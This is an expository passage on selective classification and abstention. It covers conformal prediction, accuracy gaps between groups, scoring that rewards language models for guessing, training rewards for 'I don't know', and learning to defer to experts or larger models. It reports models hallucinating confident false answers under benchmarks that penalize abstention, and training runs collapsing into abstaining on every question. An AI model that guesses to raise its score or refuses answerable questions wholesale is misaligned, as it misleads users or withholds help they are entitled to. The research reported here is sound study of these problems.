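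The softmax score is simple, but it can outperform more complex confidence measures. One such measure is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. In the 2017 ImageNet tests, the error rate at 60 percent coverage was about 10 percent with the softmax score and more than 20 percent with Monte Carlo dropout. A threshold is also easier to change than a jointly trained rejector, so a designer who is still deciding on the coverage has good reason to start with the softmax score.

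### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of classes for each input instead of a single class. The set contains the true class with probability 1 − ε for any distribution, as long as the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. To build the set, the method tries each class as the label of the new input and measures how unusual the resulting example is compared with the labeled examples. The p-value of a class is the fraction of examples, including the new one, that are at least as unusual as the new one. The set contains every class whose p-value is above ε.

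With two classes, the set can contain one class, both or neither. *Classification with Reject Option* predicts a class only when the set contains exactly one, and rejects otherwise. It treats a set with both classes as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty.

A common misreading is that a share ε of the answers will be wrong. In fact, ε is the error rate of the sets over all inputs. A set with both classes is never wrong and an empty set always is, so all the other errors fall on the answers:

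error rate among answers = (ε − P(empty set)) / P(one class).

If ε is 0.05 and the program answers 60 percent of inputs, with no empty sets, the error rate among its answers is 8.3 percent. If it answers 67 percent of inputs and produces empty sets for 3 percent, the error rate among its answers is 3 percent. The formula is exact when the program breaks ties at random and learns the true label after every prediction. Earlier papers had applied it or variants of it without adjusting for less favorable settings.

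The designer can estimate both probabilities without labels by counting sets. Suppose ε is 0.05 and 1,000 inputs produce 10 empty sets and 700 answers. About 50 of the 1,000 sets should miss the true label, including the 10 empty ones. That leaves about 40 errors among the 700 answers, or 5.7 percent.

Most applications use one fixed set of h calibration examples, which may be unrepresentative by chance. To keep the error rate of the sets below ε with probability 1 − δ, the program has to run at the stricter level ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2h)). With 500 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.055. A designer who wants a 10 percent limit must therefore run the program at 4.5 percent, and this method cannot guarantee a 5 percent limit.

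Some reject rates may also be impossible to achieve. As ε increases, sets with both classes shrink to one class, but sets with one class become empty. In a test on data about the biodegradability of chemicals, a nearest-neighbor version never classified more than about 40 percent of inputs. The same reject rate can occur at two values of ε, and the smaller value then gives fewer errors.

Other methods directly limit the error rate among answers. Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that changes in only one direction as the threshold rises, but this error rate can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by showing that one additional example has only a limited effect on the chosen threshold. *LEC* (2025) uses a different condition on the calibration errors and rejects everything if no threshold meets it. Its guarantee averages over possible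 calibration sets and test inputs, so a designer with an unlucky calibration set can still exceed the limit. SGR's guarantee is meant to cover the particular threshold it returns, except with probability δ.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

A limit on the overall selective risk can hide poor performance on a small group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts in which networks rely on misleading cues. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

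Rejecting more inputs raised the average accuracy on all five datasets, but the accuracy of the worst group rose much less or fell. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, reducing coverage from 100 to 50 percent raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the network identifies hair color in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network rejected more inputs.

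To check whether these groups were simply harder, Jones and colleagues compared each network with a hypothetical one with the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold, drawn at random from all groups. The real networks did substantially worse on the worst group.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the network's confidence when it is right and minus that confidence when it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1.5 for 95 percent of inputs and −0.3 for the remaining minority. With no rejection, accuracy is 93 percent for the majority and 38 percent for the minority. If the network answers only when its confidence is at least 1, overall accuracy rises from 90.6 to 97.4 percent, but the minority's accuracy falls to 29 percent. Jones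 and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50 percent and falls steadily if it starts below. With the same threshold of 1, a minority with a mean margin of 0.2 would improve, but only from 58 to 65 percent.

Better calibration alone may not solve this, because their groups depend partly on the true class. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients whose X-rays look a certain way have fluid around a lung. A program with the true posteriors assigns each patient a 95 percent probability of being healthy. At a rejection cost of 0.1, it classifies all 100 as healthy, including the 5 with fluid.

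Jones and colleagues propose reducing the accuracy gap between groups before adding a rejector. They trained networks with group DRO, a method designed to produce similar accuracy in every group rather than the best average. With these networks, rejecting more inputs improved accuracy on the remaining inputs in every group. Training requires knowing the group of every example, which designers don't always know, but the trained network doesn't need this information to make predictions.

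Designers can also limit the errors in each class separately, as Hjort and Helgeland did, or require a minimum coverage for each class, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits to Lei. A conformal program can calibrate separately for groups it can observe on new inputs, such as those defined by a patient's sex or age, and can then estimate the error rate among its answers for women and for men. It cannot estimate this rate separately for patients with and without the disease, because it cannot count how many empty sets each group received without knowing their diagnoses.

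## Language models that can answer "I don't know"

When nobody states a rejection cost, the scoring of a test can still set one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a language model's best answer is right with probability q, giving it earns q − k(1 − q) points on average. This is more than 0 when

q > k/(1 + k).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent confident. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75 percent. If it loses nothing, answering always raises the expected score, so a model asked for a stranger's birthday should name a date, even though a random guess is right only one time in 365. A penalty of 1/364 of a point would be enough to remove that incentive.

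Chow's conversion of raw costs gives the same result. Points are negative costs, so a right answer has a cost of −1, an abstention 0 and an error k. The rejection cost c is therefore 1/(1 + k), and the required confidence, 1 − c, is k/(1 + k). When k = 0, c is 1, so Chow's rule never rejects.

The possible answers take the place of the classes, and the proof works for any number of them. The proof requires the model to give its most probable answer, but language models often pick their words partly at random. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, always giving the first is right 60 percent of the time, while choosing in proportion to the probabilities is right only 52 percent of the time.

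### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this reasoning to explain why language models produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

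Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because developers select and tune models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks have k = 0. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

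Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. Substituting k = t/(1 − t) makes 1 + k equal to 1/(1 − t), so c is 1 − t and the required confidence is t. The instruction is therefore Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. (Chow's own t is the highest acceptable probability of error, so the two thresholds add up to 1.)

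A 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cites Chow's 1970 paper for the practice of penalizing errors. It adds the step of telling the model the penalty, so that a single model can adjust to it. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better if the penalty is high, and a bold one does better if it is low.

The follow-up tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The figures for wrong answers in this table are derived from the published accuracy and the score at k = 1.

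| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check | Share of checked answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 63% |

With k = 0, the check lowers every model's score. For GPT-5, it removes 30 points of wrong answers and 7 points of right ones, so it raises the model's score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 7/30, or about 0.23. When the questions stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, though, the check had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

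Comparing two smaller models by accuracy alone can mislead. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 of the credit for a correct one. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8 percent compared with 20.2 percent.

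### Objections to confidence targets

A stated target helps only if the model's confidence is accurate enough for the model to follow it. The four larger models abstained more at higher targets, but not nearly enough. Without the agreement check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

A single penalty also treats all errors as equally serious, although inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. The version of Chow's rule for errors of unequal severity could handle this, but the test's designers would have to set a penalty for each kind of error. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical and prefer an arbitrary but explicit confidence target. The follow-up also concedes that people rarely state such a target when they ask a question. A model that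 does well on these tests could therefore still have to infer how serious a mistake would be in ordinary use.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects to treating hallucination as mainly a calibration problem. A model may retrieve the right document and misread it, or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and what it learned in training. The paper agrees that abstaining when uncertain helps. But abstention can only withhold the wrong answers these failures produce, and a better model is needed to answer those questions correctly.

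### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier estimates a probability for each class, but a model that writes free text doesn't produce a single number for the chance that its answer is right. Designers use three substitutes for that number.

The first comes from how a model generates text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to one date but splits that probability equally among four ways of writing the date, each version gets only 0.2.

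Pretraining tends to make these probabilities roughly calibrated in the aggregate. The *Nature* paper reasons that if scaling the probabilities of all the more likely texts up or down would reduce the training loss, training would already have done so. Later training changes the probabilities for other purposes, and the paper argues that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. A designer who wants to put a threshold on a chatbot's token probabilities therefore has to check them against labeled questions first.

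Checking whether several sampled answers agree avoids the problem of wording, because it compares their meanings. But agreement doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct either. Two matching answers were right 87 percent of the time for Gemini 3 Pro but only 63 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, so the same check meets a target of 75 percent for one model and not for the other. It also can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

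The third substitute is the confidence that the model states when asked. Michael and colleagues measured overconfidence in these statements. According to the *Nature* paper, most models also had calibration errors above 70 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, when every reported accuracy was below 30 percent, so they were stating high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

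*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to combine the last two methods by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state the confidence that agreement among ten samples would indicate. The experiment failed under its preregistered plan. A later version separated right from wrong answers better, but the model's accuracy fell on one of the two tests. It also stated only two levels of confidence, which leaves a designer only one useful place to put a threshold.

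### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they lack an answer. The current version of its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right.

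Artificial Analysis launched this version in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates on it, both 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has the next lowest, 8 percent.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so these rates alone do not rank the models. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 24 wrong and abstains on 16, while another gets 40 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 54. Their hallucination rates are 60 percent and 10 percent. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores 0, the first model scores 60 − 24k and the second 40 − 6k. The first is better when k is below 20/18, or about 1.11. It wins 36 to 34 at k = 1 and loses −12 to 22 at k = 3.

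A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The benchmark's net score also accounts for knowledge, because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets k to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent. It must therefore get about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57 percent.

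The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator, so learning more can make a model's rate worse. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5 percent of the questions, all of which it now declines, it would have 84 percent right, 12 percent wrong and 4 percent unanswered. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 75 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy at 10 percent of the firm's overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate at 5 percent. The model would gain 0.5 points for accuracy and lose about 0.9 for the higher hallucination rate, so its index would fall.

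Other sources define the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates one of its hallucination rates as a share of answered questions, which makes it a kind of selective risk. By that definition, the two models in the example above would have rates of 29 and 13 percent. In the *Nature* paper, the rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, which would make the rates 24 and 6 percent.

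### Questions that have no answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience have correct answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also tested 20 models on questions that nobody could answer as asked, because the questions rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or concern something unknown. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training.

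A model asked when someone won a prize that they never won may put nearly all its probability on one year, much as a digit reader takes a coffee stain for an 8. A threshold on that probability won't stop the model from answering. However, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to abstain on unsolvable problems even though they represent internally whether a problem is solvable. That fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, since training that rewards only right answers doesn't reward a model for using this information to abstain.

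### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also put the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a reward that treats abstentions like errors with one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Training with the first reward nearly eliminated abstentions, while training with the second preserved them. The second reward sets k = 1, which teaches the model to answer only when it is at least 50 percent confident. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varies the penalty and trains a separate model for each value. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a penalty of 100 corresponds to a required confidence of 99 percent.

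These rewards have the right optimum, but training may not reach it. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, every attempt at a hard question may be wrong, so the group contains only errors and abstentions, and the abstentions always score higher. *KARL* (2026) reports that models can end up abstaining on every question. All the rewards in a group are then equal, and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

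One remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on how consistent the sampled answers are. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *TIAR* with no loss of accuracy, but outperformed a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

Another remedy is to have the model always answer and also state a confidence s, as in a method called RLCR. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is y − (y − s)², so the model gains from being right and from stating an accurate confidence. This reward has a close connection with Chow's rule. Suppose a user with target p accepts the answer only if s is at least p, and gains 1 − p if it is right and loses p if it is wrong, or y − p in both cases. Adding up this gain over all targets gives

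∫₀ˢ (y − p) dp = ys − s²/2,

which is half the reward, because y² = y. RLCR therefore trains the model for every rejection cost at once.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target the question states. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier, but their model behaved almost the same at every target. He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two errors and six abstentions, each error then gets an advantage of −1.73 and each abstention 0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The penalty cancels out, so the model can't learn from it how the targets differ.

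He and colleagues removed the division. A penalty of 9 would then dominate training, so they multiplied all the rewards at target p by (1 − p)ᵇ, which leaves the required confidence unchanged, and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions from mathematics and from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.

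Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstentions from about 19 to 49 percent and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68 to 81 percent. That accuracy was still below the 90 percent target. When told to answer every question, the model was right 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for a model trained only to answer correctly, so learning to abstain reduced its accuracy only slightly.

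When He and colleagues pooled all the questions, the larger model missed its targets by an average of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for RLCR. At equal coverage, the two methods made about the same number of errors, so the advantage over RLCR is mainly in following the target more closely and being able to abstain more often. RLCR's stated confidences were all multiples of 0.1, so setting a threshold between two multiples gave no finer control.

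Results on obscure facts were much worse than the pooled figure. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model missed its targets by an average of 37 points, which implies that only about 9 percent of its answers were right across targets from 0.1 to 0.9. Its average score was negative, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. He and colleagues attribute errors on such tests to missing knowledge, but a model most needs to abstain when it lacks knowledge.

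## Deferring to an expert whose accuracy varies from case to case

Chow's rule treats the cost of passing a case to someone else as fixed, just as "I don't know" earns the same number of points on every question of a scored test. Outside tests, that person usually has to decide the case, and the cost depends on whether they get it right. The comparison that saved money in the earlier example of two kinds of smudge leads to a more general rule.

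### The optimal deferral rule

Let e_M(x) be the classifier's probability of error on input x, which is 1 − m(x) if it names the most probable class. Let e_H(x) be the expert's probability of error on the same input, and let f be the consultation fee, on the scale where an error costs 1. If the classifier answers, the expected cost is e_M(x). If it defers, the system pays the fee and the expert errs with probability e_H(x), so the expected cost is e_H(x) + f. The system should therefore defer when

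e_M(x) > e_H(x) + f.

As in the proof of Chow's rule, choosing the option with the lower expected loss on every input minimizes the average loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this rule without a penalty for deferring, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves it with a constant penalty.

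Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert's error probability is constant. If the expert is wrong 15 percent of the time on every kind of input and the fee is 0.05, the expected loss from deferring is always 0.20. The system should then defer whenever the classifier's error probability is above 0.20, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.2. If the expert never errs, c equals the fee.

When the expert's accuracy varies, using a single value of c can give worse results than never deferring. Suppose a program screens X-rays of two equally common kinds, and consulting a radiologist adds 0.05 to the loss.

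| Kind of X-ray | Program's error probability | Radiologist's error probability | Cost of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Program |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Radiologist |

The average loss from deferring is 0.255. If the designer sets c to this average, Chow's rule makes the wrong decision for both kinds. It defers the first, because 0.30 is above 0.255, and keeps the second.

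| Policy | Error rate | Average fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule with c = 0.255 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Always defer | 0.205 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| Never defer | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Optimal rule | 0.155 | 0.025 | 0.180 |

Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a threshold on the program's confidence can defer no X-rays, only the first kind, or all of them, but never only the second kind. If the designer noticed that the cost per deferred X-ray was 0.45 and raised c to match, the program would stop deferring. The cost would fall to 0.20, and the designer might conclude that the radiologist was of no use.

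The radiologist has a slightly higher overall error rate than the program, 20.5 percent compared with 20 percent, and also charges a fee. The optimal rule still sends the radiologist half of the X-rays, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an expert is worth consulting.

### The first experiments on learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. They describe a program that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under a rejection rule, the program passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

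Their training objective therefore measures the loss of the whole system. Let sᵢ be 1 if the system defers example i and 0 if the classifier answers. The system loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × classifier's loss on i + sᵢ × (expert's loss on i + γ)],

where γ is a fixed charge for deferring. In rejection learning, the term for the expert is a constant. If the expert's loss is the same number α on every example, the two objectives are identical once the rejection cost is set to α + γ. Madras and colleagues conclude that rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer. (In training they measure loss by the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, but if the loss simply counts errors, minimizing it gives the rule above.)

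Madras and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of real records. COMPAS covers criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Heritage Health covers patients, and the task is to predict whether they have other serious conditions. Neither set came with suitable human decisions, so the researchers trained additional neural networks to simulate the expert and gave these networks information that the classifier lacked. On COMPAS, the simulated expert had an error rate of 24 percent, compared with 29 percent for the classifier. On Heritage Health, the expert's rate was 16 percent and the classifier's was 21 percent.

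These figures are weak evidence about real judges, because the additional information on COMPAS was whether the defendant later reoffended violently. No judge could know this in advance, and in some cases it reveals the outcome being predicted. The experiments do test whether a system can learn where a given expert is reliable.

In the most direct test, Madras and colleagues made the simulated expert inconsistent by reversing 30 percent of its decisions on one subgroup (defendants of below-average age in COMPAS and men in the health records). If the expert had been wrong about 24 percent of the younger defendants before this change, it would have been wrong about roughly 40 percent afterwards. Overall, the expert was now less accurate than the classifier.

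The system that learned to defer sent this expert more cases from the reliable subgroup and fewer from the unreliable one. It was more accurate than a rejection system at every deferral rate, and the best versions outperformed both the classifier and the expert. On COMPAS, roughly the first 40 percent of deferrals improved the system's accuracy. With the rejection system, the first 10 percent of cases sent to the expert were hardly better choices than the last 10 percent.

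A simpler version, which only applied two thresholds to the classifier's score, could not adapt to the inconsistent expert. The score doesn't show whether a defendant is young or old, so the deferral decision needs access to the input.

Madras and colleagues also tested a strongly biased simulated expert, whose error rates differed between racial groups in COMPAS and between age groups in the health records. They added a penalty for such differences to the system loss. The system then deferred at different rates for the two groups to counteract the bias, and achieved a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than rejection learning.

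Training such a system requires the expert's decision and the true answer for the same cases. One NIPS reviewer of *Predict Responsibly* (2018) doubted that designers would often have both, and worried that a system fitted to one expert would not suit the next. Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, because research has found common patterns in how people decide. The reviewer accepted that this could be practical, but the approach works only to the extent that experts share the same weaknesses.

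### What an expert can add

An expert can be more accurate than a classifier because the expert has information that the classifier lacks, or because the expert makes different mistakes on the same information.

If the classifier has the true posterior probabilities, an expert can be more accurate only by having information the classifier lacks. For example, the smudge is a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3. A clerk who sees only the same scan can be right at most 70 percent of the time, by always answering "4". The classifier can give that answer for free, so there is no reason to pay the clerk.

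Now suppose the clerk can look up the customer's account, and the lookup settles the matter for half of such smudges. For the other half, the clerk has to guess "4". The clerk's error probability is 0 in half the cases and 0.3 in the rest, or 0.15 on average. With a fee of 0.05, the expected loss is 0.20 for deferring and 0.30 for answering. The classifier doesn't need information about which customers the clerk can find, because the rule uses the expert's average error over everything missing from the classifier's input.

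Learned classifiers rarely output the true posteriors, so an expert can often improve on them without additional information, as Geist did with the census digits.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example that combines both advantages. The classifier can only separate classes with a straight boundary. In one part of the data, the true boundary is too complicated for the classifier but not for the expert, and in another part, the expert has information that the classifier lacks. A straight boundary works well on the smaller group that remains. The best system uses the classifier on that group and defers the rest to the expert. This also changes how the designer should train the classifier, as the next section explains.

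A better classifier can remove the expert's advantage when both have the same information and make different mistakes, but not when the advantage comes from information the classifier never receives.

### Estimating doctors' errors image by image

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied real doctors who looked at the same images as the algorithm. The task was to decide from photographs of the back of the eye whether a patient with diabetes needed to see a specialist for retinopathy, a form of eye damage. Each test image had grades from several individual doctors and a final grade that a group of doctors agreed on after discussion.

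Raghu and colleagues treated the agreed grade as the truth and estimated the doctors' error probability on each image. If two out of eight doctors disagreed with the agreed grade, the estimate would be 25 percent. They also estimated the algorithm's error probability on each image. The algorithm was more accurate on average, with an error rate of about 4 percent against the doctors' 5.5 percent, but the doctors were more likely to be right on about 5 percent of the images. Dividing the images between the algorithm and the doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent.

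Some of this improvement came from better assignment of images, and some came from additional opinions on the harder ones. If the doctors have enough time to grade every image once, leaving half of the images to the algorithm allows two doctors to grade each of the others.

The agreed grade isn't available for a new patient, so the system has to predict both error probabilities from the image. Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict whether doctors would disagree and another to predict whether the algorithm would err, then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. This worked better than using the algorithm alone or the doctors alone, but much less well than ranking by the error probabilities calculated from the agreed grades. One possible reason is that doctors can agree and still be wrong, so an image that they all misread in the same way looks easy.

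The predictions also identified a group of images, 44 percent of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors. If a hospital considered a machine's error ten times as bad as a doctor's, the rule would compare 10 × e_M(x) with e_H(x) + f, and it could still leave these images to the algorithm. However, the 44 percent figure comes from checking where the first error appeared in the ranking, so the same cutoff might let through some errors on new images.

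Ranking the images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, without estimating the doctors' errors, did less well but still outperformed both the doctors and the algorithm. It also identified an error-free group containing 35 percent of the images. Knowing the algorithm's weaknesses is therefore sometimes enough to make deferral worthwhile.

### When the classifier's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when this is true for cascades, in which a model that uses little compute handles every input first and passes some on to a model that uses more. The second model is the expert, and the compute it uses is the consultation fee.

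The first model's confidence alone is enough to decide which inputs to defer if ranking inputs by its probability of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how much that probability exceeds the second model's. Deferring the inputs the first model is least confident about then gives the highest possible accuracy at every deferral rate.

The rankings match if the second model's error probability is constant, as in Chow's rule, but they can also match when it varies. Suppose the second model is always half as likely to err as the first. Deferring then removes half of the first model's error probability, so it helps most where the first model is least confident. With a fee of 0.05, the system should defer when the first model's error probability is above 0.10. The designer can find this threshold by trying several on labeled examples, without estimating the second model's error on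 any particular input. But in the X-ray example, the rankings are reversed, because the program is least confident on the kind of X-ray that the radiologist reads even less accurately than the program does.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence fails:

- The second model is a specialist that does well on only some inputs.
- Some labels are random, so neither model can predict them and deferring wastes the fee.
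- The inputs have changed since training, and one model copes better than the other.

One experiment paired a small general image classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet and a varying share of the other photographs. When the larger model had been trained on all of the other photographs, adding its confidence to the deferral rule made little difference. When it had been trained on only 4 or 2 percent of them, the rule based on the smaller model's confidence sent it many photographs it could not classify, and comparing the two models' confidence gave much higher accuracy.

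That comparison requires running the second model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from the first model's output whether the second would do better. This network outperformed the confidence rule in all three situations. But when the specialist had been trained on 8 percent of the other photographs, its errors were harder to predict, and one version of the network fitted its training examples well but did poorly on new ones.

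### Passing questions between language models

Many services use a small language model for most questions and pass some to a larger one. The larger model is usually more accurate, but the same questions may be hard for both. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains why the hardest questions are often the wrong ones to pass on. Both models answer easy questions correctly and fail on the hardest, so the larger model helps mainly with questions of medium difficulty.

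*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on the task. The study paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion and tested whether low confidence identified the errors that the larger model would correct. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen question with such an error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen other question, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.705 for identifying the topic of a text and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for a test of knowledge and reasoning. On that test, both models were wrong on 64 to 67 percent of the questions. The larger models would have corrected another 15 to 18 percent, but these questions were not concentrated among the ones with low confidence. Pairs of larger models may behave differently.

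Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for the effect of shared difficulty. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. Let A₁ be the probability that the first model's confidence is higher on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong, and let A₂ be the same probability for the questions that the second model gets right and wrong, still using the first model's confidence. Compared with passing on the same number of questions at random, and averaged over all deferral rates, the gain in accuracy is

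a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the first model is right 60 percent of the time, the second 80 percent, and A₁ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence is unrelated to the second model's errors, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If both models tend to fail on the same questions and A₂ is 0.7, the gain is only 4 points, even though the first model's confidence predicts its own errors just as well.

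In tests with eight models on five benchmarks, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Bouchard also compared scores that estimate whether the first model is right with scores trained to predict how much the second model would help. The latter gave the best result on three of the five benchmarks, but by at most 0.65 points. For these models, the first model's confidence was therefore nearly sufficient for deciding when to defer, as expected from the analysis by Jitkrittum and colleagues when the second model is a stronger generalist.

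Deferral can give nearly all the benefit of using the expert on every question, or it can reduce accuracy. In *Intern-Decision* (2026), a small model answered 82 of 111 hard questions correctly and a large one answered 99. Passing the 42 questions on which the small model was least confident to the large model gave 97 correct answers. In one test in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), however, a specialized model was 94.1 percent accurate alone, and passing the tenth of questions on which it was least confident to the general model Gemma 4 31B lowered accuracy to 92.9 percent. Gemma must have been about 11 or 12 percentage points less accurate than the specialized model on those questions.

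Computing the confidence signal can also cost more than it saves. Pishehvar and colleagues decided which questions to pass to a large model by sampling ten answers from a small one and measuring how much their meanings differed. On school mathematics problems, this improved accuracy by up to nine points over passing on questions at random. But sampling ten answers to every question and passing on 30 percent of questions is cheaper than always using the large model only if the large model costs more than 10/0.7, or about 14, times as much per answer. Their large model was about twelve times the size of the small one, so if cost is proportional to size, sending it every question would have been cheaper.

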